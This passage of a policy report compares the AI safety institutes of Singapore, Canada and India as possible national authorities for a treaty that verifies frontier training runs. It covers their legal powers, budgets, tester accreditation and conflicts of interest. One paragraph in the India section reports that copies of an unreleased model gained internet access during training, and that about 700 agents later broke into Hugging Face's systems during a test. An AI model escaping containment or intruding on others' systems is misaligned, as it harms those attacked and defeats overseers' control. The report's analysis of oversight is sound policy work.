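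The AI Verify Foundation awards the accreditation. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks the particular testing services a firm offers against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Firms pay no fee and must renew their accreditation after 12 months.

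Accreditation applies only to specific skills. Ng said it does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The foundation also warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that a system is safe, and that the results do not cover later changes to it.

The testers have earlier work to build on. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a related project of IMDA and the foundation, tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). IMDA has also published a second starter kit, for testing agents. Testers who follow it examine an agent's logs to see which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it exceeded its permissions. Treaty inspectors would need similar habits when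 comparing a developer's account of a training run with the records of the computers that ran it.

### How private testers could work for a treaty authority

Suppose a treaty required tests of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer in Singapore declared one. IMDA could order the developer to provide access and could choose an accredited firm to run tests that the treaty organisation had approved. The firm would record its methods so that the Singapore institute or foreign inspectors could repeat the tests. IMDA would then decide whether the developer had complied and send the findings to the organisation. Using an outside firm would let IMDA begin technical checks before it had hired a large team of its own.

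IMDA would need a new law to issue that first order. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but a developer could still refuse entry to the firm's staff, as it could to any other contractor's. The firm could not demand documents, punish false answers or act for Singapore as an escort. The law could allow IMDA to bring private testers on an inspection, but IMDA's officers would have to lead it.

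The current accreditation would also not cover much of the work, because it is for firms that test generative AI applications. A tester who can make a chatbot misbehave may not know how to estimate the computation used to train it or count the chips in a data centre. The foundation could add these skills to the programme, since it already accredits firms for specific competencies and can update its standards at each renewal. It would first need guidelines for the new checks, and probably trial inspections to test them.

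ST Engineering, a Singapore technology and defence company outside the programme, may also have relevant skills. Chee reports that it plans to open a centre in 2027 to look for hidden weaknesses in the software of robots, drones and driverless taxis. It can examine finished software without the source code. Inspectors might use similar methods to check whether anyone has tampered with monitoring devices on AI chips.

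The accreditation programme helps businesses find and hire their own testers, which gives a tester some reason to please the business it is testing. For treaty work, IMDA should instead choose and pay the tester, perhaps with money from a compulsory fee on developers, and avoid firms that have recently worked for the developer. With only five accredited firms, including a large professional services company, it might sometimes have trouble finding one without a conflict of interest. The testers would need the same legal duty of secrecy as IMDA's officials, because they could learn one developer's secrets while hoping to win work from its rivals.

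### Company influence and government control

Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and develop AI models, so a treaty authority in Singapore might have to inspect their data centres. As premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, they also gained a role in setting its direction. If they still have it, the foundation would fail the independence criterion for a national authority.

The AI Verify Foundation's general membership raises similar concerns. According to the foundation's *What our general members say*, members include Alibaba Cloud and Bitdeer AI, which both provide cloud computing. The Business Software Alliance, which asked Korea to limit MSIT's investigations, is also a member. BGA, a consultancy, describes the foundation as "an opportunity for companies to shape" the development of AI technology, testing and regulation. Bureau Veritas and some other members sell AI testing,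 so the foundation may have to judge its own members' applications for accreditation.

Government ownership partly protects against this influence. As the parent body, IMDA could presumably overrule companies that tried to weaken a testing standard. The minister can give IMDA directions and, as Legal Wires notes, remove its board members at any time without giving reasons. So the companies probably could not take control of the foundation against the government's wishes.

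This protection depends on how much the government itself wants strict checks. IMDA's functions include promoting the competitiveness of the industry it regulates, and the ministry wants Singapore to have more computing capacity for AI. Members of parliament supported the new data centre rules but raised questions about competitiveness, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026). IMDA could be pressured to accept a doubtful declaration from a major investor, as MSIT could in Korea.

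The foundation partly answers the concern about its members. Its launch announcement promised a "neutral platform" for collaboration, and the foundation describes its accreditation process as independent. But a platform can be neutral between Google and Microsoft without being independent of both, and neither description covers what would happen if a member came under investigation. A simple solution would be for the foundation to keep writing test guides with industry while IMDA made every decision about an individual company. IMDA would also have to choose the testers for treaty work, so that no member could influence who inspected it.

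This is less of a problem for the institute, because its main grant comes from public bodies. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, the Digital Trust Centre's executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, said that most people consider Singapore a neutral and trusted partner with strong protection for data and intellectual property. This reputation may make foreign developers more willing to share models with the institute. If the institute took on treaty work, it would still need to disclose the university's partnerships with companies such as Ant International and keep researchers with a conflict of interest away from the relevant tests.

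### Foreign customers and the chip trade

Singapore has few developers near the frontier, so IMDA might receive only a handful of training declarations a year. The country's data centres would give it much more work, because they have a combined capacity of more than 1.6 gigawatts and a developer anywhere in the world can rent computing power in them. If one did, Singapore would have to admit inspectors to the site, even if the developer had no office in the country and had filed its declaration with its home government.

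The new cloud licence would only partly cover such rentals, because its threshold is based on revenue from users in Singapore. A provider that rented its chips mainly to developers abroad could remain below the threshold. IMDA would then have to get information from the building's operator, whose licence depends on the site's power capacity.

Singapore also has a role in the trade in AI chips. A company there can buy chips and have the seller deliver them directly to another country, so the chips never enter a data centre that IMDA licenses. To trace them, IMDA would need invoices, shipping records and help from Singapore Customs, which already houses the country's chemical weapons authority. If a treaty set up an international chip register, other governments might value these records more than IMDA's inspections in Singapore, because the records could show where unregistered chips had gone.

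## Canada: the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office in a government department, and it can examine only what companies agree to show it. Canada has no compute threshold like Korea's and no data centre licences like Singapore's. A 2022 bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister demand records from AI developers, but it lapsed in January 2025. In June 2026 the government introduced two bills on chatbots, social media and privacy, but neither appears to require anyone to report a training run.

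### An office in the innovation department

No statute creates the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and the institute describes its research goals on its website without citing any legislation. It belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament, describes it as a dedicated office inside the department. Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology in February 2026 that Canada did not yet have a general law on AI (*Evidence*, 2026).

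Ministers can therefore reorganise the institute without a new law. They could move it to another department, merge it with a cybersecurity agency or close it. A treaty organisation would want a more stable partner, although ministers could expand the institute just as easily if Parliament approved the money.

The institute also has no powers beyond the department's. ISED has legal powers in some fields, such as radio licensing, but it cannot use them to make a developer say how much computation went into a model.

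One advantage of the Canadian institute's place inside the department is that its officials already work for the minister. If Parliament let the minister inspect data centres, the minister could probably appoint some of these officials as inspectors without involving another organisation. J-AISI and the Korean AISI sit in separate public bodies, so their ministries might need a formal entrustment before giving them treaty tasks.

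### Money and staff

The institute began with C$50 million over five years. The Logic, a business news site, reported that C$27 million went to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds the academic part of the work. If that came out of the C$50 million, about C$4.6 million a year remained for the office and the government's own projects. That would pay for about 30 people at C$150,000 each, with nothing left for computing or travel.

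This is only a rough upper limit. Neither the institute's website nor ISED's briefing notes name a head or give staff numbers. It is therefore hard to judge whether the institute has enough permanent staff for treaty work, but the original budget suggests it does not.

In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. This doubles the institute's funding, though Raquel Dancho, a Conservative member of Parliament, pointed out that it was about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). The money could pay for more evaluators, who would be useful under a treaty that required model tests.

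The institute's parent department and its main research partner are both shrinking. ISED expects spending cuts to remove about 614 full-time positions by 2028–29, and the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the government's research agency, expects to lose about 510. The cuts may spare AI safety work, but the institute would have fewer experienced officials to borrow if it had to build an inspection team quickly.

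Britain might help the Canadian institute. In October 2026 the two governments agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their institutes, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. British evaluators could teach Canadian officials to test frontier models, and shared intelligence might help Canada find an undeclared data centre. But Britain could not give the Canadian institute legal authority over companies in Canada.

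### Research and joint testing

The institute's research has two streams. CIFAR runs the first, in which academics propose and lead the projects. By the end of 2025 it had funded ten short, speculative projects on subjects such as misinformation, and two longer ones, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI models that work poorly for speakers of minority dialects.

The second stream consists of projects that the government chooses and the NRC carries out. ISED listed 13, including work on deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. At the institute's launch, the NRC's president, Mitch Davies, said these projects would serve "government priorities", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

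The institute also takes part in the international network's joint tests. In a multilingual exercise led by Singapore, institutes gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. People and another AI model graded the answers. The testers found that the safeguards worked better in some languages than in others and the AI grader's reliability also varied. ISED notes that Canada contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

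This is good evidence that Canadian evaluators can work with foreign colleagues using a common method, as a treaty would require, but no company had to give them access.

### What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have allowed

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology received the bill in April 2023 and was still studying it when the institute opened in November 2024. The bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

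The Act would have covered companies that designed, developed or offered AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. Their main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems, a category the government would have defined in regulations. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of these systems, keep records and tell the minister about serious harm. The minister would have had four main powers over these companies.

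| The minister could order a company to | Condition | Value for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over its general records on risk assessments and safety measures | None | High, if the law also required records of training runs and chips |
| Hand over more detailed records on a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe the system could cause harm or biased output | Low for routine checks |
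| Carry out an audit or pay for an independent one | Reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the Act | Useful after a suspected violation |
| Stop using or offering a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe there was a serious risk of imminent harm | Might stop a release, but probably not a training run |

The first power would have been the most useful for declarations, because the minister could have used it without first suspecting wrongdoing. It would have come closer to the pass mark for compelling information than Korea's Article 40. Parliament would still have had to add a fixed timetable and a duty to record the computation used in training.

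Companies that obstructed the minister or gave false information could have faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Unlike Korea's fines, fines that large might have mattered to a frontier developer.

The Act would not have given officials a right to enter company premises. An independent auditor could have demanded help and documents from the company, but only after the minister suspected a violation. The Act also had no training compute threshold or register of data centres. Late in 2023 the government proposed extra duties for general-purpose AI systems, which would have brought the bill's scope closer to the models a treaty would cover. Even with those changes, Canada would have needed more legislation before it could admit inspectors.

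The minister could also have appointed a senior official in the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegated most of these powers to them. The commissioner could then have issued orders while the institute, in the same department, provided technical advice. This would have been a sensible structure for a national authority. Critics could reasonably have objected that the commissioner would answer to a minister who also promoted the AI industry. The structure might also not have met the Council of Europe AI convention's requirement for independent oversight.

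### The bills and strategy of 2026

The government returned to digital regulation in June 2026. In the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break, it published its AI strategy and introduced a bill on social media and another on privacy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

The social media bill, C-34, would also require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The privacy bill, C-36, would tighten the rules on personal information and require companies to be more open about automated decisions.

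These duties concern a company's treatment of its users and their data. A developer that had trained a dangerous model but not yet released it might have no chatbot users to protect. If it used no personal information, the privacy bill would not apply to it either.

The new regulator matters more for a treaty than the duties do. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told the House committee that a digital safety commission would enforce both laws. It would be the first federal body with enforcement powers designed partly for AI companies, and Parliament could later give it treaty responsibilities. Its staff would be used to demanding information from companies and dealing with refusals, which the Canadian institute has never had to do. The institute could then supply the technical knowledge.

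That would be a practical division of work, but the government has shown little sign of planning it. When Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, asked Solomon whether he would introduce an AI bill like the lapsed one, the minister talked about jobs and investment and did not answer. Solomon sounded more open in September, when he called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing", according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026).

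The strategy's other safety measures are mostly voluntary. The government will create a certificate for trustworthy AI products, and 46 organisations have signed its 2023 code of conduct for advanced generative AI, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026). A company that wanted to hide a training run could decline to apply for the certificate or sign the code.

Canada has shown more interest in international arrangements since then. Ste-Marie complained in June that the strategy did not mention a possible AI treaty, although Canada had sponsored a draft resolution on the subject at the United Nations in 2024. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration launched at the UN. The next day, Solomon discussed an international AI safety organisation with other G7 ministers, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to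 set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

In November Canada signed another declaration, along with other governments and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). None of these steps gives a Canadian official new powers, but they make it more plausible that Canada would sign an agreement and then have a reason to pass the missing law.

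### Access to OpenAI's safety procedures

The institute's best-known work with a company followed a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the shooter killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's senior staff to Ottawa and met its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March.

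Altman agreed to several changes. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI would report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and Solomon would ask the institute to examine the report. *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (paNOW, 2026) reported that Solomon also planned to have the institute examine OpenAI's model.

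Solomon said that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by 10 April (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The word suggests written procedures for handling dangerous users. It does not show that the institute could examine the model's weights or internal workings. Solomon promised a report, but in mid-June he told the House committee that the institute was still assessing the company.

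This access depended on OpenAI's consent, which the company gave under heavy pressure. Solomon had told it that "all options are on the table", the government was preparing legislation that might affect it, and the public was angry. Such pressure can produce quick results, but a national authority could not depend on it for routine work. A minister cannot summon the head of every company whenever a declaration is due, and few people would be angry if a company left a chip count out of its declaration.

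By May 2026, privacy regulators had secured OpenAI's commitment to make a list of changes, such as better protecting old training datasets, and to report quarterly until it had finished them, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI agreed to these terms too, but the regulators had legal powers. Under Canada's private-sector privacy law, the federal Privacy Commissioner can compel evidence and enter business premises while investigating a complaint, and a company that obstructs the investigation commits an offence.

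The commissioner's powers cover only personal information, so they could not support a search for undeclared training runs. Like Korea's Article 40, they also depend on a complaint, although the commissioner may start one. But they include a federal right to enter technology companies' offices, which Parliament could use as a model for a treaty law, with a change to allow visits when nobody suspects a violation.

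### Arrangements with Anthropic and Cohere

Canada also has access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could help attackers find weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic offers it to selected governments and organisations through Project Glasswing. Solomon told the House committee that Canada was taking part to protect its critical infrastructure, and he mentioned work with the national cybersecurity centre. It is unclear whether the institute has tested the model.

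Such access helps officials who have to judge what a frontier model can do. But Anthropic decides who can join, and nothing suggests that it has to admit Canada to later programmes.

The arrangement with Cohere, Canada's leading developer of large language models, is closer to a partnership. ISED's 2025 briefing lists a memorandum with the company under the institute's work on safety research and testing. The 2026 briefing describes a memorandum from August 2025 as a way to explore how Cohere's tools could improve public services. If these are the same document, its main purpose may be to help the government use AI, and testing a smaller one. Either way, a memorandum of this type normally would not allow the institute to compel Cohere to accept a test.

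### Which part of the institute would do treaty work

Ministers have less control over CIFAR's stream because researchers choose their own questions. That freedom helps them study whether a government's approach to safety makes sense, but it is a poor fit for a treaty's fixed deadlines. Academics with project grants have not agreed to be on call for inspectors, and they usually want to publish what they learn.

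CIFAR also has no public authority to question a company. Its contribution agreement with ISED funds research, so the government would need a new law and a different kind of agreement before CIFAR's researchers could review declarations. Even then, companies might object to sharing secrets with university scientists who also work with their competitors.

The office in ISED is better suited to treaty work. It already represents the institute abroad and could receive declarations, deal with the treaty organisation and provide escorts. The NRC could check technical claims, such as an estimate of training computation, because it already carries out projects on the government's instructions. CIFAR could develop new verification methods and recommend experts for difficult cases, without access to any company's file.

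This choice would put the work close to the department's industrial policy. ISED wants Canadian AI companies to grow, and Solomon has praised Cohere as a "legitimate competitor" to the world's largest developers. If an official in the same department found a gap in Cohere's declaration, colleagues and the minister might prefer a generous explanation. Korea's MSIT has the same conflict of interest. Canada could reduce its own by giving enforcement to the digital safety commission.

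Companies also have some influence over advice. Cohere's head of government affairs sits on the government's AI advisory council, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Member biographies*. A related group advises on the institute's research priorities. Its members include Deval Pandya, a vice-president of the Vector Institute in Toronto, according to the department's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. Vector is one of three AI research institutes that can use CIFAR's money to hire safety scientists.

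None of this fails the independence criterion, because these people only advise. The problem would be more serious if the same groups helped choose which companies to inspect or which tests to use. A treaty law could avoid this by limiting advisers to general methods and keeping them out of individual cases.

### Developers and data centres

Cohere is the most obvious Canadian company to ask for training declarations, but an authority could not look only at Cohere's computers in Canada. Solomon told the House committee that the company has been merging with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Cohere could train models in either country, so Canada and Germany would need to agree on who reports each run, and Canadian law would have to cover local companies that train abroad.

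LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, might also have to file. Canada and Germany plan to invest up to C$300 million in its work on a safer form of AI. Even a well-intentioned non-profit could exceed a training compute threshold. The lapsed Act, which applied only to activities in the course of trade, might not have covered it. A treaty law should therefore apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, whether or not they sell it.

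Data centres would probably create more work for the institute than developers would. The strategy names Denvr, eStruxture and ThinkOn among Canada's data centre and cloud companies. Telus, a telecommunications company, is planning three sites in British Columbia with federal support, and the government wants to build a large supercomputer for researchers. In early 2026 ISED received more than 160 proposals for data centres of over 100 megawatts each.

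Most of these sites may never open, but a single 100-megawatt site could hold 100,000 H100 chips, at about 1,000 chips per megawatt. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A register updated every 90 days could list the chips but miss the whole run, so Canada would also need advance reports from the developers using the site.

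The government has some influence over the sites it supports. It is judging the proposals on seven criteria, including energy use, cost and sovereignty, and its agreements with the winners could include a promise to report chips and admit inspectors. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed a federal framework in which developers agree to limit water use and not to pass electricity costs on to consumers (Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada's new data centre framework*). Chip reporting could be added to the framework later, though sites built without federal help could stay outside any such agreement.

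The provinces would also have to be involved. They decide how to allocate electricity, so their regulators are likely to know about a large data centre before the federal government does. The regulators' records could help a national authority find sites that companies had failed to declare.

A federal law that let inspectors into data centres would have to survive a challenge based on provincial powers. In 1937 the court in London that then heard Canada's final appeals ruled that signing a treaty does not let the federal Parliament legislate on provincial matters. Canada has since passed its Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, so the problem is probably manageable, but an operator that wanted to keep inspectors out could still argue that its data centre was a provincial matter.

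## India: the IndiaAI Safety Institute

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, but by late 2026 the government may still not have formally established it. The institute has no legal power over companies. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), under MeitY, can order any data centre in the country to hand over information, but only for cyber security purposes. Parliament would have to widen those purposes, or give similar powers to another body, before anyone in India could collect treaty declarations.

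### The hub and its partners

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small centre hands out work to other organisations. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described the institute as "incubated by IndiaAI Mission". In a call for partners that May, IndiaAI said that each partner would set up a dedicated "cell" and that the institute would divide the work among the cells by expertise. Universities, government agencies, companies and start-ups could apply.

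Relying on universities is a cheap way to start a research programme, because they already have the laboratories and the experts. Inspections would be awkward to run this way, because the centre would have to find a cell whose staff could leave for a data centre at two days' notice. A company's declaration might also pass through several organisations, some of them private firms.

Official descriptions of the institute name no director, give no staff numbers and cite no founding law. The institute also appears to have no legal personality. The cabinet put a division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company set up by MeitY, in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, so a ministry that wanted the institute to carry out treaty tasks might have to entrust them to that company. J-AISI would probably need a similar arrangement with IPA.

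It is unclear whether the institute exists as an organisation. In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY, said the mission would take on more safety projects after the institute's formal constitution, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). This suggests that the institute had not yet been formally constituted, although the wording is ambiguous. An opinion piece published that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated the institute as nonexistent. But MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, had written a year earlier that the mission had instituted it. Both accounts could be right if the institute is so far only a programme within the mission.

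*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, breaks down the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees. The institute has no budget line of its own and belongs to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the mission, which has 205 million rupees (roughly $2 million), or 0.2% of the total. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. The safety money also has to pay for research grants, so very little can be left for permanent staff. The government then halved the whole mission's funding for 2026–27, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*.

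By October 2026 the safety programme had 13 projects. The mission chose eight in 2024, before it announced the institute. The government's press office listed the other five (Press Information Bureau, 2025). One is Anvil, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, which the company Globals ITES is building with an engineering institute in Dharwad. The others include a detector for faked voices and a study of gender bias in models that advise farmers.

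Anvil could be useful to a treaty authority that had to test models. But none of the listed projects evaluates a frontier model or deals with training runs or chips. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Even if he overlooked a few academic datasets, India has much less testing experience to offer a treaty than Singapore or Korea.

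### The institute in the 2025 guidelines

In November 2025, MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The *Guidelines* divide the work of governing AI among four types of body. The *Guidelines* are not binding, so they could not create these bodies or give them powers.

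| Body | Role in the guidelines | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinate policy across government | Exists since April 2026 under a slightly different name |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advise the group | Exists since April 2026 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Do research, draft standards, test systems and represent India in the international network | Has projects, but its formal status is unclear |
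| Sector regulators, such as the central bank | Enforce the law in their own fields | Exist, with powers over their own sectors |

The government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which differs from the committee's proposal in name, chair and membership. The committee wanted the government's principal scientific adviser to chair the group, but the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The committee also suggested seats for the home and foreign ministries and several regulators. The member list in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* includes economic and scientific officials and a representative of the national security council's secretariat, but no regulator and nobody from the home or foreign ministry.

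The foreign ministry's absence from the group would matter for a treaty, because the guidelines make that ministry responsible for India's diplomacy on AI governance. The government could easily add a seat for it, but turning a group of ministers and senior officials into a body that handles declarations every day would be harder. Nothing published about the group suggests that it can give orders to companies.

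The expert committee has no such power either. Its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, and they advise the group, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

That leaves enforcement with the sector regulators. The central bank can ask a bank how it uses AI to approve loans, but a company training a general-purpose model may not belong to any regulated sector. The guidelines committee noted that India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies. It had little reason to fill this gap because its approach was to govern uses of AI rather than the technology, but a treaty on training would give the government a reason to do so.

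The institute's lack of power was deliberate. Before the launch, participants in a consultation agreed that it should not be a regulator like the European Union's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. Some thought a clear division of roles would help the institute become a trusted adviser and talk openly with industry. Companies may indeed tell an adviser more than they would tell an inspector. The same reasoning suggests that India should give treaty enforcement to a different body and keep the institute as its technical partner.

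### What CERT-In can demand from data centres

The Information Technology Act 2000 is India's main law on computers and online services. Section 70B makes CERT-In the national agency for cyber incidents. To do that job, CERT-In can demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person", and give them directions. Anyone who refuses faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (roughly $100,000), or both.

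In one respect this power is better suited to a treaty than Korea's Article 40, because CERT-In does not have to suspect the company of a violation. CERT-In can also issue standing orders to a whole industry. In April 2022 it directed companies to report cyber incidents within six hours and to keep their system logs for 180 days. Data centres and cloud providers also have to record who their customers are and when and why they hired the service, and keep these records for at least five years.

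These customer records resemble the ones that some AI proposals would require from cloud companies. If a foreign developer rented thousands of chips in Mumbai, the provider should already have the developer's verified name, the rental dates and the stated purpose. But the provider keeps the records and hands them over only when CERT-In asks. The 2022 directions do not require the provider to count the customer's chips or estimate the computation used.

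CERT-In's legal purpose is a bigger obstacle. The agency collects information to forecast, prevent and respond to cyber incidents, and an ordinary training run is not a cyber incident. CERT-In might argue that it needs to know about models that could help hackers, but that argument would cover only some models, and a company could challenge it in court. A standing order to register AI chips for a treaty would be even harder to defend.

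CERT-In could use this power on model training if something went wrong. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), whose first author had led the guidelines committee, describes an incident at a leading AI laboratory in which copies of an unreleased model gained internet access during a training run. Later, during a test, about 700 agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an Indian developer's agents did the same, CERT-In could demand the logs of the training run. But it would learn about the run only after the damage was done, whereas a treaty would require a declaration before the run began.

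CERT-In can demand information but has no general right to enter premises. Section 29 of the Act gives officials access to computers only if they suspect a breach of the rules for companies that issue digital signature certificates. Section 80 lets senior police officers search for people suspected of offences under the Act, but only in public places, which excludes private data centres. The government can also order the monitoring or decryption of data on grounds such as national security, but it does so case by case, so these orders would be a poor basis for routine inspections.

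CERT-In would therefore nearly pass the test on the power to compel, because Parliament would mainly have to add a new purpose and a reporting schedule. It would fail the test on entry. It would also need new staff, because people who investigate hacking know how to read a server's logs but may not know how to check an estimate of training computation.

### The draft rules on ministry advisories

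MeitY also issues advisories on how it expects online companies to behave. In a March 2024 advisory, it told platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after criticism from start-ups and others, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement. Neither version was legally binding in itself.

Draft rules from 2026 would make the ministry's advisories binding on online intermediaries. They have no legal force unless the ministry issues them as final rules. They are separate from the 2026 amendments on deepfakes and other AI-generated content, which the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) lists among India's existing rules.

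With binding advisories, MeitY could write a treaty's reporting duty in days without going to Parliament. However, the duty would apply only to intermediaries. The Act defines an intermediary as someone who stores, transmits or provides a service for an electronic record "on behalf of another person". A social network does this with its users' posts. A developer that trains a model on its own servers is working for itself, so it is probably not an intermediary for that activity, even if it is one for a website it also runs.

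It is less clear whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The guidelines committee pointed out that they generate text rather than pass on someone else's, and thought that intermediaries' legal immunity would not cover many such systems. A member of Parliament asked in the summer of 2026 whether chatbots were intermediaries. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depended on the service and what the AI system did, according to Nadkarni in the August edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A developer's lawyers could use that uncertainty to delay a declaration for months.

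Cloud companies are a more promising target, because the Act's definition of an intermediary expressly includes web-hosting providers. An advisory might require them to report customers who rent large numbers of chips. But an intermediary that neglects its duties usually loses its immunity for users' content as a penalty. This deters a company that rents out chips much less than a social network, which could face lawsuits over millions of posts. A court might also find that the ministry had used a rule about online content to create a duty that Parliament never approved.

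### Existing law or a new statute

The guidelines committee thought India did not need a separate AI law at that stage because existing laws already covered many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law applies to training on personal data without consent. The committee advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they were necessary. Voluntary measures would come first and supply evidence for binding rules later.

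This is a reasonable policy for a country that mostly uses models developed elsewhere and wants its small companies to adopt them quickly. It also lets the government wait until it knows which harms are common in India. But the committee was judging harms to people in India, and a treaty would also have to deal with dangers that a model trained in India could create abroad. None of the laws the committee reviewed was written to show another government how much computation an Indian company had used.

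The critics want a regulator with legal powers. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, said India needed one that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release (Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026). He thought an industry body without such powers would only let companies coordinate. His company might gain business from compulsory testing, but his argument does not depend on that.

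Ravindran and Joshi made a related criticism. They praised the guidelines but wanted compulsory incident reports and experts whose daily work was to "independently measure, monitor and inspect" AI systems. This is notable because it came from the chair of the committee that had recommended voluntary measures. A national authority would need staff much like those they describe.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, head of the company TalentiFi-X, took a position between the two. He told Business Standard that rules for models should stay voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or an AI system causes widespread harm in India, but that rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit should be binding now. The first trigger would come too late for a treaty. If Parliament began work only after an Indian laboratory had reached the frontier, nobody would have had a duty to declare the training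 run that took it there. The trigger would also not cover a foreign developer that trained a frontier model in an Indian data centre.

The government has been moving towards the critics' position. In April 2026 officials expected the new governance group to push for a single legal framework covering every AI company that operates or offers services in India (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In July Krishnan said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting rules. He noted that even the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, now controlled access to some frontier models (IANS, 2026, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*).

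On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, covering safety, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, 2026). It had not appeared by 6 December, when MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026). If the ministry is rewriting the paper to deal with frontier models, the delay could help a future treaty. But India has no bill yet, whereas Japan has at least outlined one. Even after India's Parliament passed a bill, officials would still have to write detailed rules.

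### MeitY as promoter, investor and overseer

MeitY is responsible for both AI adoption and regulation. Japan, Korea and Canada have similar conflicts of interest, but India's is greater because the state can become a part-owner of the companies it would oversee. According to the guidelines, the first four start-ups chosen to build national models under the IndiaAI Mission can receive support for up to 25% of their computing costs. The government provides 40% of this support as grants and 60% in return for equity.

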